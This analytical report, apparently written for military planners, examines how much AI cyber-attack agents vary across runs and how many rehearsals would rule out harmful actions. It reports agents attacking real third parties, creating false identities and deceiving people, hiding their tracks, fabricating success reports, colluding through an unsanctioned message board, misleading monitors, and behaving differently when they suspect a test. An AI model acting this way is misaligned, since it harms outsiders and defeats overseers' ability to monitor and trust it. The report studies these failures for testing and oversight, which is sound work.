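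The wording of the task mattered more than the choice of model. Overlap in the details fell from 0.72 on well-specified tasks to 0.52 on deliberately vague ones, such as a request to help prepare for tomorrow's meetings. Sequence similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.79. An operator can therefore remove some variation by writing a more precise tasking, but the size of the effect is uncertain because only four of the tasks were vague.

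Wang and colleagues compared the results of repeated runs rather than the paths taken. They ran 33 tasks at temperature 0 with a simulated clock, so that a slow server could not affect the timing. In 86.6% of 733 model-task pairings, every run (normally three) gave the same result. They attribute most of the remaining variation to eight tasks that depend on expiry times, rate limits, or long chains of exact steps. Their counts support a weaker claim, since those tasks account for 43 of the roughly 98 pairings that varied. Results varied in about a quarter of the pairings on those tasks, compared with about a tenth on the others.

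The 86.6% is also hard to interpret because a model that is too weak for a task fails it every time and counts as perfectly consistent. In Lee's data, the results agreed across three runs in 77.5% of pairings, but the model always failed in most of these and always succeeded in only 12.5% of all pairings. Three runs also miss a lot of variation, since an agent that completes a task 90% of the time will get the same result in all three runs 73% of the time. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examined ten attempts at each of 500 software tasks by two models and found both successes and failures on 35% of tasks for one model and 41% for the other.

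### Does an early split predict failure?

Even if runs split early, an operator may not be able to spot a bad one from its first few steps. Yagubyan recommends checking the first two tool calls against a reference run, because 60% of first differences occurred there. But the easy tasks averaged only about two calls and the hard ones three, so the first two calls made up most of a run. A run can also differ from the reference without being wrong.

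In one of four models, a Llama model from Meta, Mehta found some support for the idea that early splits lead to wrong answers. The model was right 71.7% of the time on questions where its runs split by the second step, and 85.8% of the time where they split later. However, for all four models, agreement at the second step was close to chance as a predictor of whether the final answer would be right. The early splits may also not have caused the wrong answers, since hard questions could produce both.

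Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues set out to separate these two explanations. Researchers usually score a failure predictor by how often it rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and published predictors often reach 0.85 to 0.94. But the two runs usually come from different tasks, so a predictor can score well just by recognising which tasks are hard. In the team's example, the same agent attempted two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns every run its task's failure rate, without looking at the run itself, scores 0.90 on the combined set but 0.5 within either task.

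Among runs of the same task by the same model, early predictions of success scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Predictions based on the model's internal state after the first few steps were no better. Prediction improved as runs went on, but mainly for weaker models. In one set of runs by three older Llama models, the score rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. In another set with a stronger model, it stayed at chance over the same period. Across 17 models in a third set, failures were harder to predict in more capable models (correlation −0.66). Anyone choosing the strongest available model for an operation should therefore expect less warning from its early steps, at least about whether it will succeed. These predictors did not look for out-of-scope actions, which an operator might recognise at once.

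Lee's results suggest that the early steps reveal so little because failure in these tasks usually built up from many small departures. Two runs may differ in wording within seconds, but when the same model attempted the same task, failed and successful runs used much the same tools through the first half. A difference appeared about three-quarters of the way through and was clear only by the end. Comparing runs by the tools they used may partly explain why the difference appeared so late, since a run that has used only two or three tools has had little chance to differ from another.

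Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. That estimate depends on each restarted run getting a fresh copy of the task. An agent three-quarters of the way through an operation on a live network may already have locked accounts and set off alarms, and its replacement would have to start with the network in that state.

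## How much do attacking agents vary in tests?

Researchers have seldom repeated a cyber attack often enough to measure how much the runs vary. Attack studies typically ran each model one to ten times, according to a survey cited in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026). Erdem, an independent researcher, ran four models 100 times each against one deliberately vulnerable server.

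### Four hundred attacks on one server

The server ran three services, each with a known weakness: an online shop, a remote login, and a file store that held a list of passwords. Every run began with the same instructions, which described an authorised security test and listed the phases of the attack in order. The harness limited each run to 25 steps, and Erdem counted a run as a full success if the agent broke into all three services. The 400 runs took place over 60 hours in March 2026.

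The table shows 95% confidence intervals, which are the ranges of true success rates compatible with each count. A strategy is a sequence of attack phases. The last column counts runs in which the agent found a password in the file store and then tried it on the remote login.

| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | 95% interval | Distinct strategies | Runs that reused a found password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
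| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 77–91% | 48 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 51–70% | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 46–65% | 98 | 49 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 18–34% | 69 | 57 |

The models failed in different ways. Gemini gave up within three steps in 8 runs, after a first scan wrongly suggested that the server was off, and ran out of steps in 7. The Qwen model signalled completion too early in 52 runs and gave up within three steps in 20. GPT-4o-mini ran out of steps in 23 runs and signalled completion too early in 21. All 39 of Claude's failures came during an outage at Anthropic.

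The type of failure matters to a planner because it determines the state of the target afterward. An agent that gives up after its first scan leaves the target almost untouched, but one that stops halfway leaves a partial result and perhaps an alerted opponent. Gemini broke into one or two of the three services in only 7 runs, compared with 44 for GPT-4o-mini and 54 for Qwen.

Claude's 61% success rate is misleading as a measure of the model. During its seven hours of testing, Anthropic's overloaded servers rejected 91 of 1,135 requests. The harness did not resend these requests, and it ended the run if a rejection came after the first two steps. By Erdem's counts, the agent succeeded in all 58 runs without a rejection and in 3 of the 42 runs with at least one.

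The outage grew worse as testing went on. Claude broke into the online shop in 42 of its first 50 runs but only 27 of its last 50, although neither the model nor the target had changed. A team that rehearsed only during the first half would have overestimated the success rate in the second. Erdem's first draft mistakenly counted the rejected requests as safety refusals and reported that Claude refused in 42% of runs. Erdem withdrew that figure after checking the full logs.

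These models are also weak by the standards of late 2026. Three are small or low-cost versions, and Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to what a state could achieve now. The study is more useful as evidence of how outcomes and paths can vary separately, because few other experiments have repeated one attack 100 times.

### The same result by different paths

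GPT-4o-mini succeeded in a little more than half of its runs, and each of the 56 successful runs followed a different sequence of phases. An operator who looked only at the results would miss this variation.

Erdem's measure of strategy is rough. The agent labels each step with a phase, such as reconnaissance or attacking the shop, and the sequence of labels is the strategy. Two runs with the same sequence of labels but different commands count as the same strategy, while a run with one extra step in the shop counts as a different one. Longer runs have more chances to differ, and GPT-4o-mini's averaged 24 steps. But length does not explain all the variation, since Qwen's runs averaged 12 steps and followed 69 different sequences, while Gemini's averaged 16 steps and followed 48.

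The harness also affected the paths agents took. It blocked some dangerous commands, and when an agent repeated itself or stayed too long in one phase, it prompted the agent to move on. These interventions probably raised the success rates and may have made the paths more alike. The table therefore describes how each model behaved in this harness with this tasking.

Two other flaws affect Claude's count of 28 strategies, in opposite directions. Erdem meant to run every model at a temperature of 0.3, but the harness omitted the setting from its requests to Anthropic, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. That should have made its runs more varied. The outage made them less varied, because it dominated 32 runs, nearly all of them short and almost identical. Erdem calls the count an upper bound on what Claude would have produced at 0.3, but that ignores the effect of the outage.

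Claude's successful runs followed almost exactly the same path for the first nine steps, even at a temperature of 1.0. At the 13th step, their commands were about as varied as if Claude had been choosing among 29 equally likely options (an entropy of 4.84 bits). By then it had broken in and was choosing what to do inside. An agent can read, change or delete things at that stage, so an unexpected choice there could do the most harm.

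The agents also varied in what they did after breaking in, which the success rate does not measure. Gemini, the most reliable of the four, downloaded files from the file store in 32 of its runs and left them alone in the rest. In 49 of its 56 successful runs, GPT-4o-mini kept issuing commands after breaking into all three services, until it reached the harness's limit. In a real operation tasked only with gaining access, each extra command would have added some risk of collateral effects.

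Reusing a found password is another such choice. The tasking did not mention it, but GPT-4o-mini did it in about half of its runs and Qwen in slightly more. In a real network, a password can give access to machines that the commander never considered, so two runs of one approved operation could reach different systems.

Erdem links the behaviour to memory. The harness kept Qwen's whole history but only about the last five exchanges for the other three models, which is a flaw in the comparison. But GPT-4o-mini reused passwords while Claude and Gemini never did, and all three had the same short memory, so memory can't explain that difference. The order of the attack is a better explanation. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen usually went to the file store first (in 82% and 63% of runs), so they had the passwords before they tried the remote login. Claude and Gemini usually began with the shop, as the tasking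 suggested, and guessed their way past the login before they opened the file store.

### At least once, or every time

Researchers summarise repeated attempts with two measures. If p is the chance of success in one run, the chance of at least one success in k independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the chance of success in all k runs is pᵏ. Papers often write the first as pass@k and the second as pass^k.

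An agent with Gemini's 85% success rate has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but only a 44% chance of succeeding every time. At GPT-4o-mini's 56% success rate, the chances are 98% and 5.5%. At Qwen's 25%, they are 76% and 0.1%. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini are almost equally likely to succeed at least once, but Gemini is about eight times as likely to succeed in all five runs.

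Both formulas fail when runs are not independent. Claude's 61% success rate implies an 8% chance of five successes in a row, but its failures clustered in the outage. Five runs would almost certainly all have succeeded in a quiet hour and mostly have failed in the worst one. Any shared cause can make results cluster, including a change to the model or a defender who has learned to recognise the attack.

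The right measure depends on the operation. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, but a commander who wants five separate servers to go down at the same moment needs all five attempts to succeed. If there is only one attempt, the relevant figure is p, and using the higher chance of at least one success over repeated attempts would overstate the odds.

Test reports mix average success rates with counts of challenges solved at least once, so the two are easy to confuse. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's average success rate on one set of attack scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another set, the model solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. The second set's tasks are narrower and may well be easier, but counting any challenge solved at least once also makes the result look better.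 A model with a 40% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts.

### Simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests stronger models on longer attacks, though with fewer repeats. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

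AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of the same model (a saved version of a model under development) completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Its earlier result was 2 of 10, according to *AISI's Last Ones Benchmark*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio.

Ten runs give only a vague estimate of a success rate. For a share p̂ of successes in n runs, the Wilson method gives the 95% interval as

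(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 3 successes in 10, the middle of the interval is (0.3 + 0.192) / 1.384, or about 0.36, and the half-width is about 0.25, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, the interval is about 31% to 83%. A simpler formula, p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down at the extremes. It would give an agent with 12 successes in 12 an interval of zero width, as if the agent could never fail.

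The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints overlap heavily. If both had the same true success rate, chance alone would split the nine successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The two scores are therefore only weak evidence that the later checkpoint is better.

Other evidence makes it more likely that the later checkpoint improved. It completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier checkpoint got stuck partway through. Chance alone could explain GPT-5.5's change from 2 to 3 successes. With a constant success rate of 25%, two batches of ten runs would produce different scores about four times out of five.

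AISI also reports how far each run got. The first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Since three runs completed all 32, the other seven must have averaged just under 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. These averages use more information from each run than a count of full successes does, but a planner who reads "22 steps" might wrongly assume that a typical run stops there.

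AISI's charts show a band around each average, from the worst run to the best. The bands are hard to compare across models because the number of runs differs. For example, AISI did 15 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 with a limit of 10 million tokens, but only 5 with a limit of 100 million. The gap between best and worst tends to be smaller with fewer runs, so a band can narrow even if the agent is no more consistent.

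The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found the same pattern in a joint evaluation with AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, so the nine unsuccessful runs averaged about 15 steps. CAISI also reported that the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, and that the two best results among publicly released closed models were 6 and 7 completions in 10 attempts.

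These scores don't record out-of-scope actions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes such actions in 10 of 122 runs of a different exercise in July 2026.

### Zero Energy

Results from December 2026 look much more consistent. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the institute's hardest range, which has stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12. A fault in the test equipment cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

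Twelve successes in twelve runs give a Wilson interval of about 76% to 100%. This is the first result on a long cyber range that is clearly above the earlier scores of around 30%, but the model could still fail one run in every five or six.

The runs differed much more in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A slow server could explain some of the extra time but not the extra cost, which depends on how much text the model processes, so some runs must have involved about three times as much work as the fastest.

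Under a deadline, a run that would have succeeded slowly counts as a failure. If a commander had allowed 15 hours, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs would have counted as failures. GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 42.6 hours, would have done even worse. Other limits had the same effect on a smaller scale. In Erdem's study, GPT-4o-mini failed 23 times by running out of steps. On "The Last Ones", AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens and expected that a higher limit would raise the scores. A success rate is therefore incomplete without the limit on time, steps or money that the testers set.

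The conditions also favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists limits that AISI acknowledges. The range had automated security controls but no team watching and responding, and it was smaller than most company networks. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't represent the public version. A state that builds its own agent would presumably remove such safeguards too, but it would face live defenders, who could make the results and attack paths more varied.

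### Do stronger models vary less?

Zero Energy could suggest that variation is a defect of weak models and will disappear as they improve, and the evidence on short tasks supports this. AISI's narrow tasks each test a particular skill in a self-contained set-up. On the hardest of these, the first Mythos checkpoint succeeded 73% of the time in April. On the six longest, which would take human experts 8 to 12 hours, Mythos Preview later succeeded on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the last once AISI had removed the limit on text.

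A perfect score can rest on few attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of tasks that two models both solved "with 100% reliability", in a set where each model attempted each task five times. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57% on that task. Perfect scores on many tasks are much better evidence of overall reliability, but they don't establish the success rate on any one task.

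Small chances of failure compound over a long attack, just as small chances of deviating from a path do. If a single failure ended a run of "The Last Ones", a model with a 96.3% chance of success at every step would complete the range 30% of the time, and one with a 98.4% chance would complete it 60% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and agents can often retry them, but the calculation shows how a model can appear nearly perfect on short tasks and still fail most long ones.

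Improvement does not always make outcomes more predictable. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the chance that two independent runs end differently is 2p(1 − p). This is zero for an agent that always fails or always succeeds, and highest, at 50%, when p is one half. At the first Mythos checkpoint's 30% success rate, two runs would end differently 42% of the time, compared with 48% at the later checkpoint's 60%. So if the scores are close to the true rates, the better version's outcomes were slightly harder to predict.

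Variation in outcomes therefore tends to rise and then fall on any given task as models improve. On Zero Energy, the three OpenAI models that AISI tested went from failing every time to succeeding every time, with no intermediate stage. Thesis9 adds AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, so the test conditions may have hidden an intermediate stage.

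As models master one set of tasks, their outcomes remain uncertain on harder ones. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on Zero Energy, but in Irregular's tests on real software and hardware its average success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, 30% on the medium ones, 39% on the hard ones and zero on the hardest group. These are averages over many challenges, so some of the shortfall will come from challenges that the model always failed. Even so, a military planner is likely to be interested in well-defended targets, for which the success rate is neither close to zero nor close to 100%.

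These results don't suggest that paths become more uniform as models improve. "The Last Ones" has one planted route, which limits how far successful runs can differ, while Zero Energy has no planted route. AISI found that both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. A model that can invent a way in has more ways to choose from, so its paths could become more varied even while its success rate approaches 100%. Erdem's results show that this is possible, since GPT-4o-mini, whose path looked hardest to predict (98 strategies), did not have the lowest success rate.

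### What operators learn from real attacks

Public reports of real attacks contain far less information on variation than tests do. The best-documented case is still the Chinese state-sponsored group's campaign using Anthropic's coding agent, which Anthropic reported in November 2025. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US military, describes it as the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI.

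Anthropic's own account was more qualified. The group's human operators chose the targets and made the main decisions, and the intrusions succeeded in only a small number of cases. That count can't be turned into a success rate for the agent in the sense Erdem or AISI would use, because the group did not attack the same target repeatedly, some targets were better defended than others, and the operators could step in.

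Anthropic also reported that the agent often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained logins that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This account comes from Anthropic, which supplied the model and could see what the agent did through its service, but had a less direct view of what happened inside the targets.

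False reports of success make an agent look more effective than it is. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 of 100 runs and reports each success correctly, but also claims success in a fifth of the 70 failures. Its operators will receive 44 reports of success, of which 14, or about a third, are false. They would estimate its success rate at 44% and might begin the next stage of an operation after a break-in that had failed.

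Erdem could detect this kind of error because the server's weaknesses were known and the logs recorded which services the agent had broken into. GPT-4o-mini signalled that the attack was complete in 28 runs, but it had broken into all three services in only 7 of them. It succeeded in 49 of the 72 runs without a signal, so the signal was better evidence of failure than of success. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and "complete" may have meant only that it had nothing left to try. But on an opponent's network, operators have no list of known weaknesses to check against, so they need some independent way to check the result, such as testing from outside whether the server still responds.

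## How many rehearsals would rule out a harmful action?

In US Army doctrine, a unit rehearses by practising the actions it expects to take, so that it performs better during the operation. A rehearsal shows the commander whether the timings fit together and whether people know their parts. Units usually rehearse cyber operations on a cyber range. A planner who rehearses an AI agent also wants to know whether it will take a harmful action that nobody authorised, which by definition is not an action the unit expects.

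When a program with fixed logic does no harm in a rehearsal, the main remaining doubt is whether the copy of the target is accurate. With an agent, doubt remains even if the copy is perfect, because the agent may act differently on each run. If an agent takes a harmful action in one run out of five, a single rehearsal will miss it 80% of the time.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that many agent failures are visible only in the steps the agent took, so someone has to read the log even when a rehearsal succeeds. It adds that developers have no widely accepted standard for how much agent testing is enough, and judge this project by project.

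A single run can also make an agent look more restrained than it is. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. In one, an internal research model attacked third parties' accounts, then concluded that the systems were real and stopped. When researchers restarted the model from earlier points in the run, it continued the attack most of the time.

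### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI has published the most useful count of out-of-scope actions so far. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using 122 runs across seven models. According to OpenAI (2026), each agent's task was to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves success. The instructions listed the networks the agent could attack and named several systems that were out of scope.

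AISI found that agents took 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the figure of nine runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in one of its 35 runs. The other five models had no recorded out-of-scope actions in a combined 44 runs.

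The most serious sequence came from a single Mythos 5 run that lasted more than 30 hours. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog's summary of AISI's technical report, it began when the agent could not find a way into the simulated network and searched a public code-sharing site for names connected with the exercise. The agent found the work of two unrelated developers and treated them as part of the exercise because of coincidences in wording.

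The agent then tried to get malicious code into one of the projects. It created false identities to vouch for the code and messaged real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

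AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July after noticing unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. Nothing had been monitoring the agents as they worked. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring."

The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous activity). In some runs, a mistake in the task instructions implied that no solution existed within the permitted scope. The instructions also did not specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet, and did not forbid them to deceive people. However, some agents went out of scope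 even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

Some observers thought these conditions explained most of what happened. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets.

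AISI stresses that the public cannot buy the models in these configurations. That is less reassuring for a military planner, whose agent would also need its filters off and might also encounter a network with no obvious way in.

### From ten runs to a rate

Ten of the 122 runs were affected, or 8.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. That rate pools seven models, but an operator would normally use one. Mythos 5 had nine affected runs out of 43 (21%, interval 11% to 35%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had one out of 35 (3%, interval 0.5% to 14.5%). If the two models had the same true rate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

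The five models with no recorded out-of-scope actions may have had too few runs to show any. If they shared the 44 runs about equally, each had roughly nine, and an agent that acts out of scope in a fifth of its runs has a 13% chance of completing nine without doing so.

The rate also depends on what counts as harmful. AISI's 19 actions ranged from registering accounts with outside services to the campaign against the maintainer. A commander who cares only about actions as serious as that campaign would count only one case in 43 Mythos 5 runs. The interval for that rate is 0.4% to 12%, which is too wide to show whether such actions are rare or routine.

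### Runs that affected one another

All these intervals assume that the runs were independent, and some were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's out-of-scope actions included reusing an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Sol's single affected run is therefore weak evidence of how often it would go out of scope if other agents had left nothing online for it to use.

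Dependence makes a sample worth less than its size. If runs come in groups of m, and the correlation between outcomes in the same group is ρ, then n runs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.11, the denominator is about 2, so AISI's 122 runs would be worth about 61. The interval around 8.2% would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%. Nobody has published the actual correlation, so the true uncertainty could be larger still.

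If leftovers from earlier runs encouraged later agents to go out of scope, the 8.2% rate overstates the risk from an agent launched alone. For a force that launches dozens of agents against the same network, that influence is part of the risk, and the batch of 122 runs is closer to one observation than to 122.

The evaluation group METR (2026) investigated OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. According to Scientific American, OpenAI researchers said that the agents created a replacement after the company deleted the board. A team that wants independent rehearsals would therefore have to reset everything an agent can write to, including systems outside the range, and check that concurrent runs cannot reach one another.

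### Runs without a harmful action

Suppose a team rehearses an operation ten times and sees no harmful action. If the true chance of one is p in each independent run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs, this gives an upper limit of 26%. All of the 5% is on one side because the team only wants to know how high the rate could be. For larger numbers of runs, 3/n is a good approximation.

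The table gives this upper limit for different numbers of clean runs. The last column shows the chance of at least one harmful action over 200 operations if the true rate equals the limit.

| Clean rehearsals | Highest rate still compatible (95%) | Chance of a harmful action in 200 operations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 99.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 87% |
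| 1,000 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 18% |

It takes 299 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. AISI's published range tests usually gave each model 5 to 15 runs. Those tests were meant to measure capability, for which a small sample can be informative, but that few rehearsals could miss a serious hazard.

The best guess of the rate is lower than the upper limit. A team that started out regarding every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would expect a rate of 1/12, or about 8%, after ten clean runs. A team with good evidence that similar agents behave well could reasonably expect a lower rate. But AISI's results for Mythos 5 show that a strong recent model can have a rate of around 20% in some conditions, so a team needs evidence to justify a low starting estimate.

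Even a low rate of harmful actions matters if a force uses the agent often. If the agent takes a harmful action in 0.5% of runs, ten rehearsals have only a 5% chance of showing it. Over 200 operations, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. A team would need 598 rehearsals to have a 95% chance of seeing the action.

Time is a bigger obstacle than the cost of running the agent. On Zero Energy, the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, 2,995 runs would cost about $500,000, which is modest for a military programme, but they would take more than five years if run one after another. The team would therefore have to run them in parallel on many identical copies of the range and finish before the model changed.

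Reading the logs is a larger task. AISI's 122 runs contained 212,840 messages, according to Chaos Labs, or about 1,700 per run. At that rate, 2,995 similar runs would contain more than five million. AISI screened the messages with software before people analysed them, and a large rehearsal programme would have to do the same.

Reviews of test runs can miss harmful ones. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, but the search had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They would have missed Anthropic's own Mythos 5 incident because the model misled them by repeatedly stating that its surroundings were simulated. If a review catches only half of the harmful runs, 299 apparently clean runs show only that the true rate is below about 2%.

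If one harmful action occurs, the team needs 473 runs, with no second harmful action, to show that the rate is below 1%. If the team responds by rewriting the tasking or replacing the model, it has a different agent and has to start the count again.

### From the range to the target

Any number of rehearsals can mislead if the copy of the target is inaccurate. US special forces rehearsed the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound on a full-size replica with chain-link fencing for outer walls. The real walls were solid and trapped air beneath the rotors, which contributed to a helicopter's crash-landing. Likewise, a statistical limit from 299 clean runs applies only to the conditions in which those runs took place.

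Harmful behaviour that had been rare in Mythos 5 became common when runs started at a point where the permitted routes had already failed. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's follow-up to the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated hacking challenges with clear limits on the target, and began each run with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of these runs, although only one of its 43 runs in July had led to the full campaign against a maintainer.

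Other models' rates varied widely as well. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of the simulated runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. In Anthropic's own re-creations of several incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had acted against outside parties or left their test environment roughly 30% of the time. The two tests did not measure exactly the same behaviour, but such a large gap means that neither rate depends on the model alone.

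A well-built range may be an especially poor guide to whether an agent will act harmfully, because its designers make sure that a solution exists, while an opponent's network may have no weakness that the agent can find. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, and Anthropic admits that before its incidents it had never tested an exercise with mixed signs of realism and no solution within scope. Some rehearsals should use ranges with no solution, because a team whose rehearsals all succeed learns little about what the agent does when it is stuck.

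Clearer instructions make harmful actions less frequent but don't eliminate them. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to submit its malicious code. They edited the summary of its earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs, although when asked directly it usually acknowledged that the attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

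Three out of 25 is 12%, with an interval of 4% to 30%. The instruction appeared in the summary, and the model might have followed it more reliably if the operator had included it in the tasking. Still, a team cannot treat a written prohibition as a guarantee, and asking the agent about its limits is a poor substitute for watching what it does.

An agent can also have a clean record because obstacles in the test stopped it. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in 500 simulated runs, which by the formula above would put its rate below 0.6%. But it mainly cited practical difficulties for stopping, so it might go further on a network with smaller obstacles. Claude Opus 5.5, which delivered none in 300 runs, mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope.

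Those limits are also too optimistic because the runs reused the same 100 scenarios. If a model always did the same thing in a given scenario, the repeats would add nothing. Each model would then have only 100 independent observations, and the upper limit would be 3%. Similarly, a military team can learn a lot about one range from hundreds of rehearsals on it, but to make an estimate for future targets, the team needs many different ranges that resemble them.

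A model may also behave differently in a test than in a real operation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its simulated runs that its tool results were fabricated. Such a model might attack more freely than it would in reality because it has concluded that nobody can be hurt. A model that suspects its behaviour is being tested might instead hold back. Recent Anthropic models voiced that suspicion much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at spotting the test.

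An agent can also mistake the real world for an exercise. Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was simulated, citing evidence that fitted a real person equally well, such as a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant. The researchers catalogued 15 types of faulty justification, all of which pointed towards a simulated maintainer. They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that allowed the task to continue, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training to confirm this. Anthropic examined its own training and found no single cause.

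This creates a dilemma for rehearsals. If the tasking says that the rehearsal is an exercise and the operation is real, the agent gets different input in each. If the text is identical, the agent may treat the operation as another exercise.

Safety precautions can make a test range less like the real target. After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by the start of October AISI had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests, and was able to resume most of them. These changes protect outsiders, but testers cannot observe whether an agent would attack a stranger on the internet if it has no route there. A simulated internet gives the agent that opportunity but is less realistic.

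The published analyses leave some of these questions open. AISI and Anthropic shared findings while preparing their analyses, and each has an interest in how the incident looks, AISI as the tester and Anthropic as the developer. AISI is giving METR access to the transcripts for an independent review.

### Estimating a rare rate from fewer runs

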